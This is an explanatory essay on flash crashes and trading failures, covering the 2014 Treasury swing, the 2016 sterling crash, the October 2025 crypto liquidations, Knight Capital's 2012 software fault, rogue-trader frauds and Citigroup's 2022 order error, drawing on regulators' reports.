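The US government borrows by selling Treasury bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. At 9:33 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the ten-year bond yielded 2.02%. The yield fell to 1.86% in just over six minutes, then rose back to 1.99% in the next five. Its price therefore rose by roughly 1.4% and then fell, losing most of that gain.

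The main account of the swing in Treasury bonds is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the staffs of five agencies. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998 the range had been wider on only three days, each after a major policy announcement.

The only notable news on 15 October was a weak report on retail sales at 8:30 a.m. Judging by earlier reports, a surprise of that size should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but it fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. Many investment funds had bet on rising interest rates and were buying bonds to close those bets, which may explain the strong reaction. That buying doesn't explain the swing an hour later. The staff found no exceptionally large trade during that swing and only modest changes in any group's holdings.

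Automated firms accounted for more than half of the day's trading volume, much as they did on 16 other days that the staff used for comparison. The staff called them "principal trading firms" rather than "high-frequency" because the staff saw no clear dividing line and many of the smaller firms weren't fast. While the yield was plunging, these firms' share of trading in the ten-year bond rose to 73.5%, and the banks' share fell to 21.4%.

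Between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m., waiting orders for the ten-year bond were only about 20% of that year's average for the same time of day. The automated firms made their orders smaller but kept the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow. Banks widened theirs and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. Because the automated firms normally supply most of the waiting orders, they accounted for most of the drop, and they also supplied most of the orders that remained.

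The same group of firms both resisted the price rise and added to it. Some of their programs sold as the price rose, while others bought at whatever price was available, so their combined holdings hardly changed. The staff found that these purchases mostly increased positions the buyers already had, which meant that most of the buyers were not just market makers replacing bonds they had sold.

Some of the volume also came from firms trading with themselves. These trades made up almost 15% of trading in the ten-year bond during the price rise, compared with 5.6% on the comparison days. A firm that runs several programs at once can easily trade with itself by accident. Such trades add volume without adding real buyers or sellers, so record volume was a poor guide to how much buying or selling the market could absorb, as it was in the Flash Crash of 2010.

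Trading continued throughout the swing, and the platforms for the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers. Traders can see only the orders at the ten price levels nearest the market. At about 9:39 a.m., the price of 30-year bond futures rose close enough to some large sell orders for traders to see them. The price began to fall at almost the same moment, although most of those orders never traded. The appearance of the orders is a plausible explanation for the reversal, but the timing could be a coincidence.

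The swing did little lasting damage. Nobody cancelled trades on the platforms that the staff examined, and the yield ended the day only 0.06 percentage points lower. The staff found no single cause. They asked whether the trade-off for better average liquidity might be "rare but severe bouts of volatility", which is close to the claim that failures became rarer but larger. They couldn't answer this from their data, since all the comparison days were in 2013 and 2014, when automated firms already dominated the market.

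### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), a summary of research at the Bank of England. Other sources give different figures. Bloomberg's *Liquidity Illusion Burns Traders Blindsided by Pound's Crash* put the fall at 6.1%. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* gives a low of either $1.06 or $1.12, depending on the data provider, which would mean a fall of 16% or 11% from a starting price of $1.26. Currencies have no central exchange, so there is no official lowest price.

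The decline was orderly at first. According to the report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, the pound slipped from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in eight seconds. About £252 million changed hands on the Reuters platform in that time, most of it in sales at whatever price was available. Six seconds later, at 00:07:17, almost no buy orders were left.

Noss and colleagues estimated from past trading that the sales they could observe should have lowered the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. That is enough to explain the 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds but not the much larger drop that followed. Reuters handles only 5–10% of trading between sterling and the dollar, so heavier selling elsewhere could explain part of the difference, but the disappearance of buyers probably explains more.

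BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) attributes much of the event to the time of day. London's currency traders had gone home, and the staff on duty in Asia had lower risk limits and knew less about which trading programs suited the market conditions. To limit their losses on options they had sold, some traders also had to sell more sterling as it fell. Portfolio insurance had worked in much the same way in 1987. Stop orders added to the selling.

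The Chicago exchange's automatic pause in sterling futures trading may have made sterling's fall worse. Some dealers use the futures price as a guide when they quote prices for the currency itself, so they had a reason to withdraw without it. According to the BIS report, as quoted by Pound Sterling Live, others pulled back partly because of the pause and the shortage of orders on the main currency platform. Noss and colleagues found it difficult to say how much the pause mattered.

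The best evidence on who kept trading comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018) used records covering about 90% of sterling–dollar derivatives, mostly forwards, which are private contracts to exchange currencies later at an agreed price. During the 21 minutes they counted as the crash, trading by banks and other dealers fell to less than 1% of its normal volume. Hedge funds, asset managers, HFTs and other financial firms took part in 98% of the volume, up from 35%. They bought sterling, largely from companies and private individuals, but the cost of buying and then selling rose to about 60 times its usual level.

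These figures group HFTs with pension funds and insurers, so nobody can tell how much of the buying HFTs did. They also exaggerate the dealers' retreat, because "normal" is the average over all hours on the surrounding days and midnight is always quiet. Even so, trades between dealers fell from 61% of transactions to 2%, and a quiet hour alone is unlikely to explain that change in the mix of trading.

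Limits on how much risk dealers could carry seem to explain their withdrawal during that collapse better than fear that sellers knew more than they did. A dealer who buys sterling from a customer usually sells it on to another dealer. During the crash, dealers could offset only 31% of their customers' trades this way, so anyone who kept buying risked being stuck with a falling currency. Schroeder and colleagues found no evidence that dealers were losing out to better-informed customers. If anything, the dealers were better informed.

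Buyers returned without any market-wide halt, and the order book began to fill again about two and a half minutes after the first sharp drop. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) that no systemically important financial institution had suffered material losses. Trading costs were still slightly high the next day. The main losers were probably investors whose stop orders sold near the bottom.

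### How automatic liquidation works

The crypto crash of 10–11 October 2025 depended on a mechanism that played no comparable part in the other two cases. Most crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders deposit only part of a position's value as collateral, so they can make bets much larger than their deposits.

In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange forcibly closes, or "liquidates", the position after a 9% fall. If it can sell quickly, at 9% to 10% below the starting price, the deposit covers the loss. But if the price has already fallen 12%, the position has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

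An insurance fund normally covers such shortfalls. When the fund runs out, the exchange closes some of the winning positions held by traders who bet on a falling price, and uses part of their profits to cover the shortfall. This is called auto-deleveraging. Exchanges with more than 95% of perpetual futures trading choose which positions to close by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by their leverage, the size of the bet relative to the deposit. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) traces this method to the exchange BitMEX. A trader with a 20% profit and leverage of five scores 100, and is closed out before a trader with a 30% profit and leverage of two, who scores 60.

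Each forced sale pushes the price down a little, which can trigger the next trader's liquidation. Auto-deleveraging adds no further sales of futures, because the exchange closes a losing trader's position against a winning trader's. But it can still cause sales of the coins themselves. Many market makers own coins and protect themselves by betting that futures prices will fall. If the exchange closes those bets, the market makers are left with unprotected coins that are losing value, and they may sell them.

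### Crypto-assets, 10–11 October 2025

Real news triggered the fall. Ved recounts in *The Great De-Leveraging* that China tightened its controls on rare-earth exports on 9 October and President Trump threatened to retaliate the next day. An announcement of large tariffs on Chinese goods followed. Bitcoin dropped to 18% below its record high, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

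Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, counted slightly more than $17 billion in liquidations, including $10.08 billion on the exchange Hyperliquid, $4.58 billion on Bybit and $2.31 billion on Binance. The total value of open futures positions fell by 30% in a day, from $208 billion to $146 billion. That drop is more than three times the amount liquidated, so falling prices and voluntary sales must account for much of it.

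Hyperliquid's public records make its use of auto-deleveraging unusually easy to study. The exchange closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, through almost 35,000 actions affecting more than 19,000 accounts. Chitra estimates that losing traders left a shortfall of about $100 million, and that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than it needed. The second estimate is less certain because it depends on reconstructing what would have happened without the forced closings, and because Chitra revised the figures after critics objected to how an earlier version measured losses.

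Binance acknowledged in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* that parts of its platform also failed briefly after 21:18 UTC. Its reference prices for three tokens then went wrong between 21:36 and 22:15. Some customers had used these tokens as collateral, so a false drop in a token's price could trigger liquidation even if the customer's bet had not lost money.

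Binance denies that these faults caused the crash. It says that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before the reference prices went wrong (CoinDesk, 2026). If so, the faulty prices probably didn't trigger the crash, but they could still have worsened the remaining liquidations. Binance has an obvious interest in this account. It first reported $283 million in compensation and later more than $328 million, while Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) puts the total offered to customers and businesses at around $600 million.

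Outages are especially harmful when liquidation is automatic. Baumgartner found that in an earlier crash on Binance, customers could not log in to add collateral or close their positions, while the program that liquidated those positions kept running. Old orders can also do harm, as stub quotes did in 2010. Binance said that buy orders that customers had placed years earlier contributed to steep falls in some smaller coins in October 2025, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

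No trading halt across exchanges stopped the crash. Forced selling tends to end once the traders with the most borrowed money have lost their positions, which probably happened here. The damage lasted longer than in the other two cases. CoinMarketCap's *October Crypto Crash Left Market Makers Holding Coins, BitMEX Reports* says BitMEX blamed auto-deleveraging for driving market makers away and leaving the thinnest order books since 2022. BitMEX competes with the exchanges it criticized, but Chitra also reports that open positions on Hyperliquid were still down by nearly half at the end of November, although those on Binance had recovered.

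### Borrowed money and speed

A market with as much borrowed money as crypto had in October 2025 would be fragile even if people handled every order, so that month's crash should not be counted as a failure of high-frequency trading. The price fall that wipes out a trader's deposit is one divided by the leverage: 50% at a leverage of two, 10% at ten, and only 0.8% at 125, the highest that some crypto exchanges offer. Share-index futures in Chicago allow leverage of about 10 to 15.

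Older exchanges face the same basic danger. In March 2022, a rapid rise in nickel prices threatened to exhaust the money the London Metal Exchange could draw on when traders default. Clearinghouses also have rules for sharing such losses, but according to Chitra, people generally apply them, and only the clearinghouse's member firms have to pay.

A liquidation program sells at once, whereas a human broker can telephone a customer, ask for more collateral and wait. The people who carried out portfolio insurance in 1987 also held back most of the sales their formulas called for. The October 2025 crash is therefore some evidence that automatic selling can deepen a fall in prices, but little can be learned from it about HFTs, because none of these accounts of it separates their trades from everyone else's.

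Chitra also gives a mathematical reason to expect larger failures. Under certain assumptions about how profits are distributed, as an exchange grows, the share of profit that its most successful trader is guaranteed to keep shrinks towards zero. Chitra infers that auto-deleveraging must become either more frequent or more severe for top traders. This prediction concerns the size of exchanges, not their speed, and can't be tested with one day's records.

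### Whether such events are becoming more severe

Officials have suspected for years that sudden swings are becoming more common. In 2015, after the Treasury swing and a jump in the Swiss franc, Chris Salmon of the Bank of England warned that such "short sharp shocks" could happen more often, Reuters reported. The BIS described the sterling crash as one of a series of flash events in a broader range of markets than before.

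Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, lists several of them. Sinclair defines a flash event as a move of at least five standard deviations, followed by a shortage of orders or by prices that differ between trading venues. The currency events for which the list gives a size are these:

| Date | Currency | Largest move | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Japanese yen | 4% | 4 minutes |
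| January 2015 | Swiss franc | 41% | 20 minutes |
| March 2015 | Euro | 2% | "Minutes" |
| August 2015 | New Zealand dollar | 10% | 2 minutes |
| January 2016 | South African rand | 8% | 10 minutes |
| October 2016 | British pound | 9% | 1 minute |

The moves don't become steadily larger or faster. The franc's move was by far the largest, and it happened because Switzerland had just stopped holding its currency at a fixed rate to the euro. Sinclair adds a fall in the dollar against the yen in 2019, which was slower than the sterling crash and much smaller relative to normal movements. Five of these seven events happened between January 2015 and October 2016, so the list looks more like a cluster than a rising trend.

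The list also consists of known cases rather than every trading day that met a single rule. It starts in 2010, when electronic trading was already common, and ends in early 2019. The closest thing to a systematic count is the agencies' comparison of daily ranges in the Treasury market, which ranked 15 October 2014 fourth since 1998. That is good evidence that the day was exceptional, but one day's rank can't show a trend.

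Whether failures in crypto-assets have become larger depends on how they are measured. Liquidations in October 2025 set a record in dollars, but the value of open futures positions had risen by 41% in the previous quarter alone, and liquidations tend to be larger in bigger markets. In February 2026, bitcoin fell by nearly $15,000 in 24 hours, roughly a fifth of its price, and soon regained most of the loss. Roberts (2026), in *What caused the massive Bitcoin crash*, called this the worst such episode since 2022, despite the record liquidations only four months earlier. One unconfirmed theory is that traders in Hong Kong who had borrowed heavily caused the fall.

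Better records may also explain part of the apparent increase. When banks traded currencies mainly by telephone, a collapse lasting 40 seconds around midnight might have left no trace, because dealers could have stopped quoting until morning. Some dealers left their telephones unanswered in 1987, which is a reason to doubt the claim of some veteran traders that people used to offer prices whatever the conditions. In 2016, those who withdrew were again largely banks.

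## Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in US shares, made millions of unintended trades. The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly collapsed. Unlike the swings in Treasury bonds and sterling, this failure mainly harmed one firm.

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, much of it for brokers that serve small investors. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the agency's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The details below come from the order unless another source is cited.

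### How the fault arose

Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones. To buy 500 shares, for example, it might send an order for 200 to one exchange and one for 300 to another. Such a program needs a counter of the shares it has bought, so that it stops at 500.

An old SMARS function called Power Peg had a counter like this. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS, which accidentally disabled it for Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, so nobody noticed that it would now send orders indefinitely if switched on.

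In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new NYSE program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight deleted Power Peg from every server.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

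Knight had little time to prepare, since the NYSE's program won approval only a month before it started, according to *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012). But haste can explain at most the errors of July 2012, because Knight had stopped using the old code nine years earlier and had disabled the counter seven years earlier.

### What happened that morning

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when Knight received some orders for pre-market trading. One of its systems began emailing a group of staff about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

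After the opening, Power Peg began sending orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system detected that the exchanges had already filled the customers' orders, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

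Senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account" as soon as the market opened. This account temporarily held several kinds of trades, including some that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because of this mixture, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new trades were coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or send automatic alerts. It also fell behind when volume was high, so some of its figures were wrong.

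While SMARS kept trading, technology staff searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a natural response to a failure on the code's first day, but it made the failure worse because orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

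### How the loss grew

A runaway program's loss is roughly

loss = r × t × c

where r is the exposure it adds per second, t is the number of seconds until someone or something stops it, and c is the loss per dollar of exposure. Knight could lose money both on the shares it had bought and on those it had sold, so its exposure was the sum of the two, $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, r comes to about $2.5 million a second. A loss of $460 million means that c was about seven cents.

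Knight lost money partly because its own orders moved prices. If a firm's buying pushes a stock steadily from $10 to $11, the firm pays an average of $10.50 a share. If the price has dropped back to $10 by the time the firm sells, it loses 50 cents a share, or almost five cents per dollar spent. Popper (2012) gave a similar explanation for Knight's losses in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*.

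Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could stop SMARS. At the average rate, the runaway trades would have passed the limit in about a second. If the limit had blocked orders, the loss would have been around $140,000, according to the formula.

The formula simplifies by treating r and c as constant. The rate, r, probably changed when Power Peg started running on more servers. The loss per dollar, c, probably rose, since large positions move prices more than small ones. If c grew in proportion to exposure, the loss would grow with the square of the time. The table compares this assumption with a constant c, with both set to give the actual loss after 45 minutes.

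| Time until stopped | Exposure | Loss if c is constant | Loss if c grows with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 | Less than $100 |
| 2 minutes | $296 million | $20 million | $0.9 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million | $23 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

Some of the loss may also have come from pairs of trades that left Knight's position unchanged. The data firm Nanex, as reported by the International Business Times, suggested that the program kept buying at the higher quoted price and selling almost immediately at the lower one. It seemed to do this about 40 times a second in shares of the energy company Exelon. Each pair of trades loses the gap between the two prices, so this part of the loss depends on the number of trades.

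The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published almost two years earlier, describes a very similar hypothetical failure. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends $720 million of orders, or $6 million a second. This isn't directly comparable with Knight's $2.5 million a second, because some orders never lead to trades and purchases can offset sales. Still, the SEC did not underestimate how fast a program could add exposure, though it assumed a delay of only two minutes and Knight took 45 minutes to stop its program.

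### The market access rule

The SEC gave that example to justify Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which first applied in July 2011. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. They must have pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. These controls must reject orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication.

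Some firms wanted to count only completed trades towards the limit. The SEC required them to count orders when sent, because a fast program can have many orders waiting that all execute before anyone reacts. If only trades counted, a firm with a $2 million limit, $1.5 million of shares and $1 million of waiting buy orders would be within its limit, but could exceed it a moment later if those orders executed. The SEC let firms discount orders that were unlikely to execute.

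The checks have to suit how a firm trades. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades by hand can rely on manual checks. But if any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic.

In 2010 the SEC was most worried about brokers that let customers send orders to exchanges without any checks. It expected firms trading through their own systems would often have adequate controls already. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the SEC's market access rule, but the SEC found gaps in Knight's compliance with every major part of the rule.

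| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed the firm's capital limit | Limits for some groups and accounts, but no automatic block for the whole firm |
| Block mistaken or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but inadequate checks on what SMARS sent out |
| Describe the controls in writing | An incomplete document that left out one market-making desk until July 2012 |
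| Review regularly whether the controls work | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance every year | A certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The most useful control Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. If a customer wants 500 shares and SMARS has already bought 500, the next order must be a mistake. This check could have stopped Power Peg almost immediately, without Knight having to set a limit on position size. Knight did check prices, but not on orders that customers had sent before the market opened, including the 212 that set off the failure.

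Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to set its prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost in the failure. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. Exchanges had already brought their own cases. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, these included a Nasdaq case in December 2011 against Jefferies, which later led Knight's rescue.

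### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a program's trading and cancels its waiting orders. At an SEC meeting in October 2012, industry participants proposed that exchanges operate such switches, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. A good pre-trade control makes t in the formula almost zero, but a kill switch works only after someone or something has recognized the failure.

A manual switch might therefore have done little for Knight. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening, but the firm left SMARS connected while it looked for the cause. A disconnected market maker can't fill its customers' orders or offset the shares it already holds, so staff who don't yet understand a problem may hesitate to disconnect. That is a good reason to decide in advance when to stop. Knight already did this in one part of its business, where certain strategies shut down automatically if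 they lost too much.

### Effects on other traders

Knight's trades moved many prices sharply. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the volume and contributed to a price change of more than 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, reported that Wizzard Software's shares rose from $3.50 to more than $14 and Harley-Davidson's fell by 12%.

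Prices broke down in these individual stocks without a market-wide crash, probably in part because Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced. Knight bought only about $350 million more than it sold, so it put little pressure on the market as a whole. If the program had only sold, it would have added $6.65 billion of selling, more than the $4.1 billion that the mutual fund company sold in the Flash Crash.

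The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. After the Flash Crash, exchanges had adopted fixed rules on how extreme a price must be before they cancel a trade, and the SEC refused to make an exception for Knight. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses", Financial Planning reported. Cancelling more trades would have reduced Knight's loss by taking money from people who had traded with it in good faith. It would also have weakened other firms' incentive to check their software.

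The size of a firm's loss therefore depends partly on cancellation rules as well as on its software. According to the SEC, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent out a large number of options orders priced at $1, and exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

### The rescue

Knight first put its loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million, including related costs. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), the firm had $1.5 billion of equity at the end of June, so the loss was a little less than a third of its capital. The loss still put Knight's survival in doubt, because it had only $365 million in cash and relied on short-term funding that lenders could quickly withdraw. Its share price fell 75% in two days, and clients including Vanguard and E-Trade stopped sending it orders.

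On 6 August, Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco and three other firms invested $400 million in Knight in return for preferred shares. These were convertible into about 73% of Knight's common stock at $1.50 a share, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*. The stock had closed at $10.33 on the day before the failure. Knight Capital Group (2012) explained in a notice that existing shareholders didn't get a vote because the board judged that the delay could ruin the firm. Knight merged with Getco the following July.

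### Speed and delay

The SEC argued that the speed of automated trading can turn a "manageable error into an extreme event". Knight's loss supports this. Its system made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, while a person mistakenly sending one order every ten seconds would have made 270. With the same exposure per trade and the same loss per dollar, that person's mistake would have cost about $31,000. However, people can also lose a lot by entering one enormous order.

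Speed did not cause the fault, and it explains little of the delay in stopping it. In *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable* (2012), Schapiro blamed "basic technology 101 issues", which seems right. Knight could have prevented the failure by having a second person check the servers, testing Power Peg in 2005, or reading the emails. If Knight lost money at a constant rate, almost 90% of the loss came after the first five minutes of trading, which doesn't fit the idea that automated failures unfold too fast for anyone to stop. Speed made the failure somewhat harder to stop, because the volume of trades slowed the monitoring tool.

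The disabled counter suggests one way automation could make failures rarer but larger. A program can work reliably for years with a hidden defect that does no harm, then repeat the same mistake millions of times in one morning. But Knight's failures were not especially rare. Besides the $7.5 million loss in October 2011, the same market-making desk made other erroneous trades in the months before August 2012.

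## Trading firms' losses before and after automation

Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012 shows how much a faulty program can cost a firm in one morning. But in the best-known cases, human mistakes and frauds cost firms more than program faults did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if automation had made failures rarer but larger. The table gives losses in US dollars at the exchange rates of the time.

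| Firm | Cause | Time until stopped | Loss | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | A trader's hidden bets | 2½ years | $1.5 billion | 2.6 times its capital; the bank failed |
| Société Générale, 2008 | A trader's hidden bets | 2 to 3 years | $7.1 billion | Slightly less than its 2006 profit |
| UBS, 2011 | A trader's hidden bets | 3½ months | $2.3 billion | Survived |
| Mizuho Securities, 2005 | Typing error | Minutes | More than $300 million | Survived |
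| Citigroup, 2022 | Typing error carried out by a program | 14 minutes | $48 million | Minor |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Program fault | Under an hour | $38 million | Minor |
| Everbright Securities, 2013 | Program fault | Minutes | About $30 million | Minor |

### Hidden bets

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. He was supposed to profit from small price gaps between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carries little risk. Instead he bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds and hid his losses in secret accounts. He could do this because he also managed the office that recorded his trades, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official British inquiry.

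A minister told the House of Lords that Barings' hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). They had reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. Barings had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of 1994.

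About a quarter of the loss came on a single day, roughly as much as Leeson had lost in total by the end of 1994. His bets stayed hidden for years, but once they were large enough, they lost money very quickly even without fast computers.

Jérôme Kerviel began making unauthorized trades at Société Générale, a French bank, as early as 2005, according to eWeek's *Report Suggests Société Générale Bank Controls Subverted* (2008). The bank did not identify the fraud until 18 January 2008. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reported that the bank lost €4.9 billion and expected its 2007 profit to fall by 82% to €947 million. That implies a 2006 profit of about €5.3 billion.

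Société Générale's own investigators found that control staff rarely broke the procedures but didn't systematically check beyond them. People who follow a checklist this closely can miss a new kind of fraud just as a program would. The bank also had too few control staff for its growing trading business, according to a review by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers described in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

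Kweku Adoboli made unauthorized trades at UBS in London from 1 June to 14 September 2011. According to 4NI's *FSA Fines UBS £29.7m*, most of the $2.3 billion loss came from index futures, and late bookings helped disguise the positions.

Two of these three frauds happened after computers had taken over most trading on major exchanges, so automation didn't eliminate this kind of failure. In those two, Société Générale and UBS each lost more money than Barings had, but they were also much bigger banks, and neither collapsed.

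### Typing errors and program faults

Human errors can also cause losses quickly. In December 2005 Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, meant to sell one share of a newly listed company, J-Com, for ¥610,000, but offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. The Tokyo exchange's system failed to process the cancellation, and Mizuho lost about ¥40 billion. The mistyped order cost several times as much as either program fault in the table.

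On 20 August 2013 Goldman Sachs began using new software to match its own options orders with those of clients. A configuration error turned conditional orders into live ones and priced them all at $1. About 16,000 of these orders went to exchanges in less than an hour before the market opened, and 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The SEC found that Goldman had set its price checks too loosely for orders sent before the opening. An employee had also lifted several automatic blocks that cut off orders when too many went out at once.

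Goldman lost $38 million, but could have lost $500 million if exchanges hadn't cancelled or repriced many of the trades, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Knight, which had to keep most of its trades, lost slightly less than $500 million.

A faulty trading program can disturb a whole market without doing much damage to the firm that runs it. On 16 August 2013, a program at Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, mistakenly bought about 7 billion yuan of shares and briefly pushed the main Shanghai index up by more than 5%. The firm's initial loss was only about 194 million yuan.

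### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

A failure can also involve both a human mistake and a program. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms, fined the business £61.6 million in total. These details come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

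The trader was hedging a client's trade in futures on a world share index. A spreadsheet tool for building such orders was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into Citigroup's order system. The trader entered the 58 million in the field for index units instead of the field for dollars, and each unit was worth more than $7,600.

The trader then checked a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

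At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, without scrolling down. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but without the data feed it couldn't display this basket's value. A second pop-up displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

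| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading program | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold | | $1.4 billion |

The program sold only 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but that was 24 times what the trader had intended. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The timing makes it very likely that the sales caused most of the fall, though the regulators wrote only that the two coincided. There were probably fewer buyers than usual because it was a public holiday in the UK.

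Two teams were supposed to catch such errors. One was covering for colleagues on leave and escalated none of its 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, its staff were calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why. The other team's software filtered out most of the warnings, and an email about the problem went out 20 minutes after the order had ended. The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed Citigroup with a rapidly growing bet against European shares, and canceled the order at 9:10:30.

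The program made the mistake worse by selling hundreds of different shares in 13 countries in 14 minutes, which nobody could have done by hand. But it also limited the mistake by spreading its sales over the day in proportion to each share's usual volume, whereas Mizuho's order went to the exchange all at once. When the trader cancelled, the program had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it received. Citigroup lost $48 million, or 3.4 cents per dollar of shares sold, about half of Knight's loss per dollar of exposure.

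A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order before it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. New York's limit was $4 billion in 2022, so it would still have allowed an order worth about $3.5 billion, 60 times the intended size. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a share after a large price move. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the Covid pandemic, and nobody reviewed it again until after the failure.

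### One losing day in 1,238

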